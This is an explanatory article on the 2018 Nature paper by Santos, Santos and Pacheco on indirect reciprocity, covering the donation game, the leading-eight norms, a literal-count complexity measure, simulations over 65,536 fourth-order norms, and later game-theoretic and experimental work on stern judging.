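# Social Norm Complexity and Past Reputations: The 2018 Nature Paper by Santos, Santos and Pacheco

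## Reputation, cooperation and the question the paper asked

In *Social norm complexity and past reputations in the evolution of cooperation*, published in *Nature* in March 2018, Santos, Santos and Pacheco asked how much a community must remember about its members, and how complicated its moral rules must be, for reputation to keep people helping one another. They simulated tens of thousands of possible rules on a computer and found that extra memory and complexity added very little to cooperation. Stern judging, a simple rule that ignores a person's earlier reputation, kept cooperation about as high as any of the elaborate rules did.

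The paper is about indirect reciprocity. People often help others at some cost to themselves, and evolutionary theorists have to explain how this behaviour survives when those who take help and give none come out ahead. If the same two people keep meeting, direct reciprocity can explain it, since each can return the other's favour or withhold it. Indirect reciprocity covers people who may never meet again. Nowak and Sigmund (2005), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity*, summarise it as "I help you and somebody else helps me". Efferson and Fehr (2018), in *Simple moral code supports cooperation*, a commentary on the paper, give an example in which Angela has a sandwich that Emmanuel would value more than she does. Her reciprocity is direct if she gives it to him because she knows from earlier dealings that he is cooperative, and indirect if she has only heard so from others.

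The biologist Richard Alexander named indirect reciprocity, and *The complexity of human cooperation under indirect reciprocity* (Santos, Pacheco and Santos, 2021) traces the models that grew out of the idea. Biologists care about it because humans, unlike ants or bees, cooperate on a large scale with people who are not their relatives. Economists have a more practical interest, because a growing share of trade takes place between strangers, and a buyer in an online auction knows little about the seller except their reputation.

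### The donation game

Nearly all of these models use the donation game, in which a donor meets a recipient. The donor can cooperate, paying a cost c to give the recipient a larger benefit b, or defect, doing nothing. The main simulations in the 2018 paper use b = 5 and c = 1.

In a single meeting, the donor is always better off by 1 for refusing. But suppose everyone plays once as donor and once as recipient. Each player ends up with 4 if everyone helps and with nothing if no one does. A lone refuser among helpers ends up with 5, which makes a community of helpers hard to sustain.

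Reputation can change this calculation. A bystander watches each game and labels the donor good or bad, and the label spreads through the population, for instance by gossip. The 2018 model assumes that everyone shares the same labels, though other researchers have since relaxed this assumption. Donors can decide whether to help based on the recipient's label, so a donor who refuses may receive less help later.

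Observers use the social norm, or assessment rule, to label a donor after the game, while donors use a strategy, or action rule, to decide whether to help. Discriminators, who follow the best-known strategy, help recipients with a good label and refuse those with a bad one. In the 2018 model, the whole population shares one norm, but strategies differ from person to person and spread as people copy those who earn more. Whether a norm sustains cooperation therefore depends on which strategies take hold under it.

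### Judging Alice

Suppose Bob has a bad reputation and Alice, as donor, refuses to help him. Whether she was wrong to refuse, or would have been wrong to help, depends on the norm. Three norms recur in this literature.

Observers who use image scoring label Alice good if she helps and bad if she refuses, whoever the recipient is. Those who use simple standing label her bad only if she refuses to help a good recipient. Those who use stern judging also label her bad if she helps a bad one. The table gives Alice's new label in each case, with Carol as a recipient in good standing.

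| What Alice does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses Bob, who is bad | Bad | Good | Good |
| Helps Bob, who is bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses Carol, who is good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps Carol, who is good | Good | Good | Good |

All three norms give the same judgment in Carol's case but differ in Bob's. Under image scoring, a discriminator who refuses to help Bob, as her strategy requires, gets a bad label and may then go without help herself. Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, describes the dilemma that withholding help from people with low scores damages one's own reputation, but giving to defectors erodes cooperation.

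Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, calculated the long-run value of a good label in a community of discriminators whose norm ignores the donor's own label. It is exactly b, the same as receiving one extra donation. With the 2018 values, and leaving mistakes aside, a good label is worth 5 to Alice, and refusing Bob saves her 1 under any norm. Under image scoring, refusing also loses her the label, so she ends up 4 worse off than if she had helped. Under simple standing, she keeps the label either way, so refusing leaves her 1 ahead. Under stern judging, she would lose the label by helping Bob, so refusing leaves her 6 ahead.

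Under image scoring, discriminators put themselves at a disadvantage when they punish defectors. People who help everyone do at least as well as discriminators, and can grow in number until there are enough of them for defectors to exploit. Nowak and Sigmund saw this in their early simulations, where bursts of defection followed a build-up of undiscriminating altruists. Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), in *A tale of two defectors*, showed that once people make errors, image scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity, whereas a standing rule, which excuses justified refusals, can. Theorists have found special assumptions under which image scoring can still work. Nowak and Sigmund mention one, that people learn more about others as they grow older and their social networks widen.

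Laboratory evidence supports image scoring more than the theory does. When experimenters give people money and let them donate to strangers, players favour those who have given before. But information about context also seems to help. In one experiment that Nowak and Sigmund review, players cooperated more when they learned what their partner had last done, and more still when they also learned the score of the person who had been on the receiving end.

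### The leading eight

Theorists sort norms by how much information observers use. A first-order norm, such as image scoring, uses only the donor's action. A second-order norm adds the recipient's reputation, which observers need to judge Bob and Carol differently under simple standing and stern judging. A third-order norm adds the donor's reputation, so observers may judge the same act differently depending on whether the donor is good or bad.

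The number of possible norms grows quickly. With one yes-or-no fact to consider there are two situations to label, and hence 4 possible norms. With two facts there are 16, and with three there are 256. (These counts include the norms that leave some of the facts unused.)

In papers published in 2004 and 2006, the theoretical biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched this whole third-order space. A donor who can see both reputations faces four situations, which allows 16 strategies and makes 4,096 pairs of a norm and a strategy. They looked for pairs that keep nearly everyone cooperating once everyone has adopted them, and under which no rare newcomer with a different strategy can do better. Eight pairs met both conditions, and researchers call them the leading eight.

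Under all eight norms, according to Glynatsi and colleagues, good people help each other and stay good by doing so. Anyone who refuses to help a good person becomes bad. A good person may refuse to help a bad one and still stay good, and a bad person can become good again by helping someone good. Glynatsi and colleagues add that human behaviour fits these principles fairly well, although the evidence is mixed on whether people accept the punishment of wrongdoers as justified.

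The principles leave open how to judge three acts: a good donor helping a bad recipient, a bad donor helping a bad recipient, and a bad donor refusing to help a bad recipient. Each can count as good or bad, and the eight possible combinations give the leading eight. The disagreement over Bob in the table above is a small part of the disagreement among these norms. Simple standing and stern judging are the only two of the eight that ignore the donor's own reputation. Image scoring is not one of the eight, because its users condemn justified refusals.

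Glynatsi and colleagues confirmed the result two decades later, when they derived exact conditions for stability by a different route and recovered the same eight. But the result only concerns maintaining cooperation that already exists. Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed a very large population in which everyone follows one strategy and a few newcomers try another. Their result does not establish whether a community would reach that state from a mix of strategies, or arrive at such a norm from a mix of norms.

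### When norms compete

Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, took up the second half of that problem. They simulated 64 tribes of 64 people. Each tribe had its own norm, drawn at random at the start from the 256 norms of up to third order, and its members could use any of the 16 strategies. In every generation, each person played the donation game once with every other member of the tribe, and strategies that earned more gained more followers. Tribes occasionally came into conflict. A richer tribe was more likely to win, and the loser's norm then shifted towards the winner's, one entry of the rule at a time, while a few of the winners migrated into the losing tribe.

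Pacheco and colleagues ran this simulation 500 times for each value of b they tried, letting 9,000 generations pass each time before they began to record. The tribes converged on stern judging whether the conflicts took the form of imitation, replacement in proportion to wealth or a war of attrition. The form of conflict affected only how fast they got there. Pacheco and colleagues coined the name "stern judging" in this paper because punishment under the norm is implacable and forgiveness is prompt. Every encounter offers one good move and one bad one, and a single good move restores a bad person's standing. Michihiro Kandori had proposed a related norm in economics in 1992, which reduces to stern judging when its order is fixed.

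Passing on a norm one entry at a time is somewhat contrived, as Pacheco and colleagues acknowledge. They also ran a test that does not depend on this assumption, holding each norm fixed while all 16 strategies competed under it. Stern judging still did better than standing and simple standing over a wide range of benefits, and image scoring did by far the worst. Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2016), in *Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies*, found that which norms lead also depends on the size of the community.

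### The gap

By then the 2018 project was well under way. Fernando Santos recalls in *The simple logic of cooperation* that in late 2013, while he was preparing a PhD application, Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco suggested that he include a study of past reputations. He liked the plan but expected a long and tedious computation covering tens of thousands of norms. He wanted results to show Iwasa, who was about to visit the group in Lisbon, but he had not finished the simulations by the time Iwasa left. The work later formed part of his doctoral thesis, *Dynamics of Reputation and the Self-organization of Cooperation*.

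The suggestion was to let observers and donors use a fourth piece of information, the recipient's reputation one step earlier. Santos and colleagues saw a reason why the norms that succeeded in third-order models might not succeed here. Donors in these models can act on the same reputations that observers use to judge them, so the extra information increases the number of possible strategies from 16 to 256. Some of the new strategies may upset a norm that was safe without them. For example, a donor might help only those who are good now and were good before, and refuse anyone who has just recovered from a bad reputation. Ohtsuki and Iwasa's models did not include this strategy, so their search could not settle whether the leading eight norms would withstand it.

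It was also unclear whether people could follow such rules. Nowak and Sigmund point out that even second-order judgement is difficult, because knowing whether Alice was justified in refusing Bob requires knowing Bob's past, and judging that requires knowing about the people Bob dealt with, and so on. A shared public label removes the need to trace this history, but in laboratory experiments, according to the 2021 review by Santos and colleagues, limited working memory made standing hard for people to adopt. Norms that use past reputations can be much harder to follow. Fernando Santos gives an example in which you are good if you help someone who has been good twice running, if you are already good and help someone who is good now but was bad before, or if you are bad and refuse someone who has been bad twice running. Hardly anyone could keep that rule in mind while gossiping. Earlier work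 had ranked norms by order alone, which does not capture this kind of difficulty, so the 2018 paper introduced a separate measure of complexity.

Santos and colleagues asked which, if any, of the moral principles behind the successful norms and strategies of the third-order models remain valid in the larger space. They also asked how the mental effort of judging and acting by a norm impairs the performance of the people who live under it.

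## How the paper measured complexity and tested 65,536 norms

A fourth-order norm adds the recipient's previous reputation to the donor's action and both players' current reputations. If Alice refuses to help Bob, who has a bad reputation, an observer may judge her differently depending on whether Bob has been bad for a while or had a good reputation until recently.

Each of the four facts has two possible values, so an observer can face 2^4 = 16 situations. A norm assigns a verdict of good or bad to each situation, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 possible norms. A donor knows only three of these facts when deciding, because the fourth is the donor's own action. A strategy specifies whether to help or refuse in each of the eight situations those three facts produce, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible strategies.

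The 65,536 norms include all the simpler ones. Santos and colleagues write each norm as a string of 16 ones and zeros, with a one for each situation in which the donor is judged good. Stern judging is 1001 repeated four times, because its verdicts don't depend on the donor's own label or the recipient's past reputation. The norm "all good" is zeroth-order, the bottom of the complexity scale, and gives everyone a good label whatever they do.

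### Counting literals

The complexity measure κ reflects how observers have to combine the facts, which a norm's order leaves out. To find κ, write down the condition under which a donor is good, as a set of alternatives joined by "or", where each alternative is a list of facts joined by "and". Logicians call this layout disjunctive normal form. Then shorten the formula as far as possible and count the literals, meaning every appearance of a fact or its negation. ("The donor refused" is the negation of "the donor helped", so it counts as one literal.)

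| Norm | Order | The donor is good if | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 1 | the donor helped | 1 |
| Simple standing | 2 | the donor helped, or the recipient is bad | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Stern judging | 2 | (the donor helped and the recipient is good) or (the donor refused and the recipient is bad) | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Judging | 3 | (the donor helped and the recipient is good) or (the donor refused and the recipient is bad and the donor was already good) | 2 + 3 = 5 |
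| Judging past | 4 | the same as judging, or (the donor refused and the recipient is bad and the recipient was good before) | 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 |

Simple standing is short because it has only one offence, refusing a good recipient. A donor avoids it by helping or by meeting a bad recipient. In their 2021 review, Santos and colleagues count 3 literals for this norm instead of 2, because they write it as "the donor helped, or the donor refused and the recipient is bad". The words "the donor refused" are redundant, since a donor who did not help must have refused. Removing them brings the count back to 2.

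The formula for stern judging cannot be shortened in this way. The right act depends on the recipient's reputation, so the formula has to mention both the act and the reputation twice. Judging is stricter than stern judging towards donors who are already bad, because they cannot recover by refusing to help another bad person. The judging past norm lets a bad donor recover by refusing someone who has only just become bad.

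Stern judging's formula is twice as long as simple standing's, though both norms use the same two facts. A norm can also have a high order and a modest κ. Suppose a donor is good only if they were already good and helped someone who is good now and was good before. That norm uses all four facts, but its κ is 4, the same as stern judging's. The hard-to-remember rule from *The simple logic of cooperation* has 11 literals as Fernando Santos words it, and 10 once shortened.

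Readers can also find κ by eye. The table below lists all 16 verdicts of stern judging, with G for good and B for bad.

| Recipient now / before | Good donor helps | Bad donor helps | Bad donor refuses | Good donor refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good / good | G | G | B | B |
| Good / bad | G | G | B | B |
| Bad / bad | B | B | G | G |
| Bad / good | B | B | G | G |

The rows and columns must be ordered so that neighbouring ones differ in exactly one fact. The top row also counts as next to the bottom row, and the left column as next to the right one. The task is to cover every G, and no B, with rectangular blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 cells, making each block as large as possible and letting blocks overlap. A block of 2^k cells adds 4 − k to κ. Larger blocks add less because they leave more of the facts open, so it takes fewer literals to describe them.

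In the table for stern judging, the Gs form two blocks of four, in the top left and bottom right corners, and each block adds 2 to κ. For simple standing, the Gs fill the left half and the bottom half, forming two overlapping blocks of eight that add 1 each. The highest κ of any of the 65,536 norms is 32, which occurs when the Gs form a chequerboard. No two Gs touch, so eight single cells add 4 each. Engineers use such tables, known as Karnaugh maps, to simplify circuits. For the full set of norms, Santos and colleagues used a standard algorithm in the software package Mathematica.

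The count for strategies, κs, is calculated the same way, from three facts. Always helping and never helping both have a κs of 0. A discriminator checks one fact, so its κs is 1. Helping only people who are good now and were good before has a κs of 2. The 2021 review describes a "parochial" strategy with a κs of 6, in which donors help only people whose present and past labels both match the donor's own.

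### Do longer formulas mean harder rules?

The complexity measure comes from psychology. In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), Feldman showed volunteers pictures of imaginary amoebas whose nuclei differed in shape, size, shading and number. They saw all the members of a new "species" on one half of a screen and all the non-members on the other for a few seconds, then sorted the amoebas from memory. Across 41 types of rule, people made more mistakes as the shortest formula for the rule got longer. Stern judging has the same form as one of six classic rules that psychologists had tested decades earlier, in which two features are either both present or both absent. That rule has the second-shortest formula of the six, and people found it the second easiest.

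Formula length and whether the smaller or larger group of amoebas counted as the species together explained only about half of the variation in scores. Feldman found more unexplained variation for rules with more features, which is a drawback when applying the measure to norms with four inputs. The scores also came from sorting amoebas, which is quite different from judging neighbours.

Feldman also allowed formulas that κ does not. Judging past shrinks from 8 literals to 6 if its last two alternatives are merged into one: the donor refused, the recipient is bad, and either the donor was already good or the recipient was good before. Santos and colleagues acknowledge that such rewriting can save a few literals, so κ is an upper bound. They kept the fixed layout because finding the shortest formula of any kind is computationally hard. Economists often measure a strategy's complexity by counting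 the states of a simple machine that describes it, but the 2021 review notes that this could become unfeasible across so many norms.

The choice of logical operators matters more. *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026) compares the shortest formulas for all 65,536 rules with four yes-or-no inputs, the same set of functions as the norms here, and finds that the distribution of lengths varies greatly with the operators allowed. If "matches" were allowed, stern judging would become "the donor's action matches the recipient's label", which has two literals, as few as simple standing. The chequerboard norm would drop from 32 literals to 4. Stern judging looks simple with or without this operator, but the ranking of the elaborate norms depends heavily on which operators are allowed.

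### The simulation

Santos and colleagues tested every norm the same way. In the main simulations, the population has 50 members (Z = 50), with b = 5 and c = 1 as before. The norm stays fixed throughout each run, which proceeds as follows.

1. Each person starts with a strategy drawn at random from the 256, and with random present and past labels.
2. The program picks someone at random, X, to reconsider their strategy. With probability 1/Z, here 1 in 50, X takes up a new strategy at random. This is called mutation.
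3. Otherwise the program picks a second person, Y, as a possible role model. It works out the average payoff of each, F_X and F_Y, over 2Z = 100 donation games against random members of the population. After every game a bystander relabels the donor according to the norm.
4. X copies Y's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(F_X − F_Y)).
5. Fifty rounds of steps 2 to 4 make one generation, and a run lasts 15,000 generations.

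Under the formula in step 4, people are likely but not certain to copy someone who earns more. If X and Y earn the same, X copies Y half the time. The chance rises to 73% if Y is ahead by 1 and 98% if Y is ahead by 4. If Y is behind by 1, X still has a 27% chance of copying Y.

People also make three kinds of mistake, each with a probability of 1%. A donor who means to help may fail to, perhaps for lack of time or money. A bystander may give the donor the wrong label. And anyone may misremember a label, which can lead a donor to treat the recipient wrongly or a bystander to misjudge the donor. Apart from these mistakes, everyone agrees on each person's label.

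The simulations produce a cooperation index, η, which is the share of all interactions in which the donor helped. This test is more demanding than Ohtsuki and Iwasa's because the population starts with a mix of strategies and has to reach a cooperative one, then withstand about one random newcomer per generation. However, unlike the tribes in the 2006 study by Pacheco and colleagues, people in the simulation can't abandon a bad norm for a better one. The results therefore rank norms by how well people do under them but don't show whether a community would adopt them.

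With 15 runs for each norm, one pass through the whole set took nearly a million runs.

### Which norms kept people cooperating

Few norms produced high cooperation. In the third-order space, where donors choose from 16 strategies, about 2% of the 256 norms (roughly five) had an η above 0.9. In the fourth-order space, about 0.2% of the 65,536 norms (roughly 130) did. Many of these 130 use the recipient's past, so there are many ways to use the extra memory well, but a fourth-order norm picked at random is much less likely to produce high cooperation than a third-order one.

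With the larger set of strategies, only four of the leading eight remained among the most cooperative norms: stern judging, judging, score judging (which Glynatsi and colleagues call consistent standing) and an unnamed norm. Simple standing, standing, strict standing and another unnamed norm did worse. Simple standing no longer sustained cooperation, although it and stern judging had been the two leading second-order norms. Observers condemn a good donor who helps a bad recipient under the four successful norms, but not under the other four. Santos and colleagues went on to connect this difference with a rule about enduring reputations.

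The two groups overlap in complexity. Applying the definition of κ to the four successful norms gives 4 (stern judging), 5 (judging), 6 (the unnamed norm) and 7 (score judging). The others have 2 (simple standing), 3 (standing), 4 (strict standing) and 6. Strict standing is as complex as stern judging but does worse.

The central result comes from comparing the best norm at each level of complexity. The best norm at κ = 0 is "all good", followed by image scoring, simple standing and standing at the next three levels. Stern judging is the best at κ = 4, with an η above 0.9, and no more complex norm does better. For every κ above 4 the best norm is a fourth-order one, so the extra memory helps if a community is going to have a complicated norm anyway, but it does not raise cooperation above what stern judging achieves.

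### Complicated behaviour and its price

A short norm might still lead people to use complicated strategies, so Santos and colleagues calculated the average behavioural complexity, ζ, under each norm. This is the average κs of the strategies, weighted by how often people used each one. If people were discriminators 90% of the time and helped only those with two good labels in a row the other 10%, ζ would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1.

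Some behavioural complexity is unavoidable, since strategies with a κs of 0 ignore reputations and cannot protect cooperation from defectors. Stern judging, judging and score judging all combined a high η with a low ζ, meaning that people under these norms cooperated often while using simple strategies.

Santos and colleagues then added a cost that rose with the complexity of a person's strategy, γ × κs, with γ set to 0.1. A discriminator paid 0.1, a tenth of the cost of a donation, and someone with the parochial strategy would have paid 0.6. Unconditional defectors paid nothing, which gave them a small extra advantage over anyone who discriminated. The best norms at κ = 4 still reached the highest levels of cooperation. Cooperation fell most under the more sophisticated fourth-order norms, which no longer promoted it.

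Only donors bear this cost. Observers can apply a norm of any length without it, and they make mistakes at the same 1% rate under stern judging as under a norm with 32 literals. Real people would presumably get the longer norm wrong more often. The simulation therefore favors complicated norms, and because they gained nothing from this, the case for stern judging is somewhat stronger. Because the error rate is the same for every norm, the simulation also does not measure how much cooperation a community would lose by adopting a norm that its members find hard to apply.

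A single value of γ cannot show how the ranking of norms changes as the penalty for complexity rises. The 2021 review varied γ for four norms: judging, stern judging, standing and L4, the unnamed member of the leading eight that did worse in 2018. Some norms produced high cooperation when there was no penalty, while others produced a middling level that persisted at higher penalties. The best norm therefore depends partly on how hard people find it to follow a complicated strategy.

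### Checking the assumptions

The choice of the recipient's past as the fourth fact was somewhat arbitrary, since observers might care more about the donor's own past. Santos and colleagues also tested the 65,536 norms that use the donor's past instead, both with and without the cost of complexity. Cooperation again peaked at κ = 4. Among norms with a κ of 5 or less, fourth-order norms generally produced less cooperation than lower-order ones, whichever person's past they used.

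The other checks covered far fewer norms: the leading eight, image scoring, "all good" and two hybrids. One hybrid applies simple standing to recipients who were good one step earlier and stern judging to those who were bad, and the other does the reverse. For these norms, Santos and colleagues ran longer simulations, with 50 runs of 100,000 generations, and varied the population size, the benefit-to-cost ratio, the rate at which people misremember labels and the probability that a donor's reputation is updated. For the leading eight, they also tried mutations that changed one entry of a strategy at a time instead of replacing the whole strategy. The overall picture stayed the same, and it also held when people who meant to refuse sometimes helped by accident.

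Santos and colleagues had found in 2016 that the leading norms depend on the size of the community, so population size was the check most likely to change the result. Stern judging still combined high cooperation with low complexity in both small and large populations. The mutation rate may matter more. Fernando Santos reports in his thesis, *Dynamics of Reputation and the Self-organization of Cooperation*, that when people try out new strategies very often, cooperation can rise or fall depending on the norm. The 2018 simulations used a low rate of one revision in 50.

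## The rule behind the successful norms and the case for simplicity

Having found that few norms produced high cooperation, Santos and colleagues searched the successful fourth-order norms for something in common. They found a pattern in how observers judge donors who meet people with settled reputations. An enduring good recipient has a good label now and had one a step earlier. An enduring bad recipient was bad both times. The pattern has two parts:

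- Any donor who helps an enduring good recipient becomes good, and any donor who refuses one becomes bad.
- A good donor who refuses an enduring bad recipient stays good, and a good donor who helps one becomes bad.

The first part fixes four of a norm's 16 verdicts, because the donor may be good or bad and may help or refuse. The second part fixes two more. The other ten cover bad donors who meet an enduring bad recipient, and all donors who meet someone whose label has just changed. Each of these ten verdicts can be good or bad, so 2^10 = 1,024 norms fit the pattern. Only about 130 norms had a cooperation index above 0.9, so at least seven in eight of those that fit must fall short. The pattern is therefore not sufficient for high cooperation. Santos and colleagues present it as necessary, but they found it by searching simulation results for one set of parameters and did not prove it.

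Stern judging fits the pattern because its observers always approve of helping good recipients and refusing to help bad ones. Simple standing departs from it in only one case, where a good donor keeps a good reputation after helping a recipient who has remained bad.

The donation game suggests why that verdict matters. By refusing to help a bad recipient, discriminators gain an advantage over unconditional helpers of 1 under simple standing and 6 under stern judging. If 2% of recipients are bad, these advantages average only 0.02 and 0.12 per game. In a population of 50, a gap of 0.02 does little to stop unconditional helpers from spreading by chance, and defectors can then exploit them. This is probably only part of the explanation, since simple standing did well when donors had just 16 strategies to choose from.

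### From the pattern to simple morals

The paper's case for simplicity runs as follows:

1. A norm must fit the pattern to reach the highest levels of cooperation.
2. Stern judging is the simplest norm that fits it.
3. The length of a norm's formula reflects how hard people find the norm to use.
4. Simple moral rules are therefore enough to sustain cooperation, and communities do not need to keep track of past reputations.

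No formula shorter than stern judging's fits the pattern, as can be checked by hand. Any formula that fits must make helping good in one setting and refusing good in another, so it needs at least two alternatives, one containing "the donor helped" and the other "the donor refused". Each alternative also needs a fact about the recipient, or observers could not tell the two settings apart. The formula therefore needs at least four literals, which is the κ of stern judging.

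But three other norms also fit the pattern with four literals, because either alternative can use the recipient's past label instead of the present one. For example, a donor might be good if they helped someone who was good before or refused someone who was bad before. Stern judging is the only one of the four that ignores the past. All four have the same number of literals, so the reason to prefer stern judging comes from the simulations, where Santos and colleagues report that every third- or fourth-order norm with comparable cooperation had a higher κ.

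The title of Efferson and Fehr's commentary repeats the paper's main conclusion. But both men were among the four referees *Nature* thanked for reviewing the paper, so their commentary does not show how independent readers received it.

### Other kinds of game

The 2018 simulations used only the donation game. Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, looked at a wider range of situations in which two people act at the same time. Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets S and the defector gets T. There are three classes of game:

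- In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S, so defecting always pays more. The donation game belongs to this class.
- In a snowdrift game, T > R > S > P, so the best reply to a defector is to cooperate.
- In a stag hunt, R > T > P > S, so each player does best by matching the other.

Peña and colleagues also studied 65,536 "fourth-order" norms, but their fourth fact is what the other player did, whereas the 2018 paper used the recipient's past reputation. Their study therefore cannot show whether remembering past reputations would help, though it can show how well the leading eight work in other games. They paired every norm with each of 16 strategies, making 1,048,576 "moral systems". For each pair, they calculated whether a rare newcomer with a different strategy could do better in a very large population that already followed that norm and strategy.

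All of the leading eight were stable in every prisoner's dilemma, but in stag hunts, people who help everyone could invade four of them. Under these systems, a player with a bad label still cooperates with good partners, so a good player who meets one gets the payoff T by defecting and R by cooperating. R is larger in a stag hunt, so people gain by helping bad players unless they lose their good label by doing so.

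The table compares this result with the 2018 pattern. All of the leading eight match the pattern on five of the six verdicts it fixes, so whether each one fits depends only on the first column of verdicts. The other two columns show the remaining verdicts on which the eight differ.

| Norm | Good donor helps bad | Bad donor helps bad | Bad donor refuses bad | Fits the 2018 pattern | Resists unconditional helpers in all three classes |
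|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Bad | Good | Yes | Yes |
| Judging | Bad | Bad | Bad | Yes | Yes |
| Consistent standing (score judging) | Bad | Good | Bad | Yes | Yes |
| Unnamed | Bad | Good | Good | Yes | Yes |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | Good | No | No |
| Standing | Good | Good | Bad | No | No |
| Strict standing | Good | Bad | Bad | No | No |
| Unnamed | Good | Bad | Good | No | No |

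The same four norms pass both tests, and because the methods are very different, the pattern is less likely to be an accident of the 2018 settings. But the prisoner's dilemma results limit what the pattern can explain. In that class of game, a community that already cooperates can keep cooperating without condemning people who help the bad. In the 2018 simulations, communities had the harder task of reaching cooperation in the first place.

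Stern judging does less well when snowdrift games are included. Peña and colleagues found that the most stable cooperative systems are "consistent", meaning that observers approve of exactly those people who follow the community's own strategy. Only two of the leading eight are consistent: stern judging paired with discriminators, and consistent standing paired with "contrite discriminators". Contrite discriminators act like ordinary discriminators while their reputation is good, but help everyone while it is bad.

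The two strategies differ only when two bad people meet. In a snowdrift game with T = 10, R = 9, S = 6 and P = 0, two bad discriminators both defect under stern judging and get 0. Observers approve, and in the next round each cooperates with a good partner, for a total of 9. A contrite newcomer cooperates with the bad discriminator instead and gets 6. Observers disapprove, so the next partner defects, and the newcomer gets another 6 while regaining a good label. The newcomer's total is 12, so contrite behaviour can spread. This happens whenever 2S > R + P, which holds for a third of the snowdrift games that Peña and colleagues considered.

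Under consistent standing, with the same payoffs, two contrite people with bad reputations cooperate, become good and cooperate again, earning a total of 18 each. Someone who defects in the first round earns 10, stays bad and earns only 6 in the next, for a total of 16. When errors are rare, consistent standing with contrite discriminators is the only member of the leading eight that no other strategy can invade in any of the three classes.

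By the 2018 measure, consistent standing has a κ of 7, and its strategy has two literals, one more than the ordinary discriminator's. Stern judging remains the simplest top performer in the donation game, but a community that wants one moral code for every kind of dilemma needs a somewhat longer one, which still ignores past reputations. Peña and colleagues assume that people apply the same code in every game. People who could recognise the game and switch codes might manage with norms that are less stable.

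### Is the shorter rule easier for people?

In their 2021 review, Santos and colleagues describe formula length as a relatively good guide to how easily people learn logical rules. But they call for laboratory and field experiments to find out how much of a burden complexity is in practice and which way of writing the rules best reflects how hard people find them. Experiments on repeated games suggest that the economists' method of counting states also reflects how hard a strategy is for people to use.

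Their own test gives a further reason for caution. The best norm depended on the penalty for complicated strategies, and with no penalty, standing produced high cooperation, as did judging and stern judging. Standing does not fit the 2018 pattern, so norms outside it can still support a good deal of cooperation.

The 2018 paper also cites work by the psychologist Kiley Hamlin in which very young children, some only five months old, preferred characters who had helped others. Young children also preferred characters who harmed those who had hindered others. Santos and colleagues call this a "fingerprint" of stern judging.

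Larger studies have since weakened this evidence. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, a coordinated replication across many laboratories, used the "hill" scenario from the original research and found evidence against a preference for helpers. The effect may be weaker than earlier estimates, appear later in development or not exist. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* cites five papers that failed to replicate the preference but reports a positive result, using a different scenario that involved a ball and measuring where infants looked instead of what they reached for. A preference for helpers fits image scoring and stern judging equally well. Only a preference for those who punish hinderers would favour stern judging over image scoring, and the replications concentrated on the simpler preference for helpers.

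Studies of adults test this more directly. Tateishi and Imada (2026), in *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, review experiments on whether people consider the recipient's reputation when they judge a donor, and the results are mixed. Milinski and colleagues found no difference in how players treated defectors when they could also see how the defectors' past recipients had behaved. Ule and colleagues let players buy this information cheaply, and conditional cooperators who relied only on the donor's action outnumbered those who also used the recipient's past behavior by about two to one.

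Several other studies found that people considered the recipient's reputation when a donor had refused to help, but not when the donor had helped. This matches simple standing, under which observers approve of any help and so need to check the recipient's reputation only after a refusal. Under stern judging, they need to check it every time. The laboratory results therefore somewhat support the idea that people prefer shorter rules, but the rule they seem to prefer is shorter than stern judging and did worse in the simulations.

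Tateishi and Imada also ran an experiment in which 604 people in Japan rated donors from 0 (bad) to 100 (good). Donors who refused good recipients scored about 16 points lower than those who refused bad ones. Donors who helped bad recipients scored only about 4 points lower than those who helped good ones, and participants generally rated both kinds of helper as good. Stern judging correctly predicts the lower score, but under that norm helping a bad recipient would make the donor bad. The recipient's reputation affected ratings of helpers more when donor and recipient both belonged to the participant's own group, even though the groups were based only on a preference for paintings by Klee or Kandinsky.

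One result fits none of these norms. When Tateishi and Imada asked participants whether they would donate to each donor, participants were more willing to give to donors who had refused a good recipient than to those who had refused a bad one. Tateishi and Imada have no clear explanation for this. The donations were hypothetical, so it is uncertain whether participants would have behaved this way with money at stake.

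### Finer labels and longer records

Santos and colleagues suggest that their results may help designers of online reputation systems. They cite earlier theoretical work on trading platforms, in which publishing a seller's detailed feedback history led to no more cooperation than publishing only the latest rating. But they acknowledge that their own model would need changes before it could apply to such platforms. In their 2021 review, they add that users may find simple rules easier to understand and so be more likely to follow them.

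Online ratings and people's judgments often have more than two levels. Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki (2025), in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, gave each participant one of 18 scenarios in which donor and recipient could each be good, neutral or bad. Participants' judgments followed a simple pattern in which helping anyone raised the donor by one level, up to good, and refusing lowered the donor by one level, unless the recipient was bad, in which case the donor's level didn't change. A good donor who helped a bad recipient therefore stayed good, contrary to the 2018 pattern. Yamamoto and colleagues regard this norm as an extension of standing.

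They then modelled a population that used this norm. When errors were rare and new strategies appeared steadily, defectors took over at first, but people who helped those with good or neutral reputations eventually displaced them, and cooperation rose to nearly 100%. This was an easier test than the 2018 simulations because donors had only eight strategies to choose from, compared with 256. Still, it shows that a more forgiving norm, close to the one people seem to use, can sustain high cooperation.

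A three-level label also carries some of the history that the 2018 paper treated as a separate fact. Under the norm that Yamamoto and colleagues found, a bad person has to help twice to become good again, so observers who know only the current label can still tell someone partway through this recovery from someone who has not begun it.

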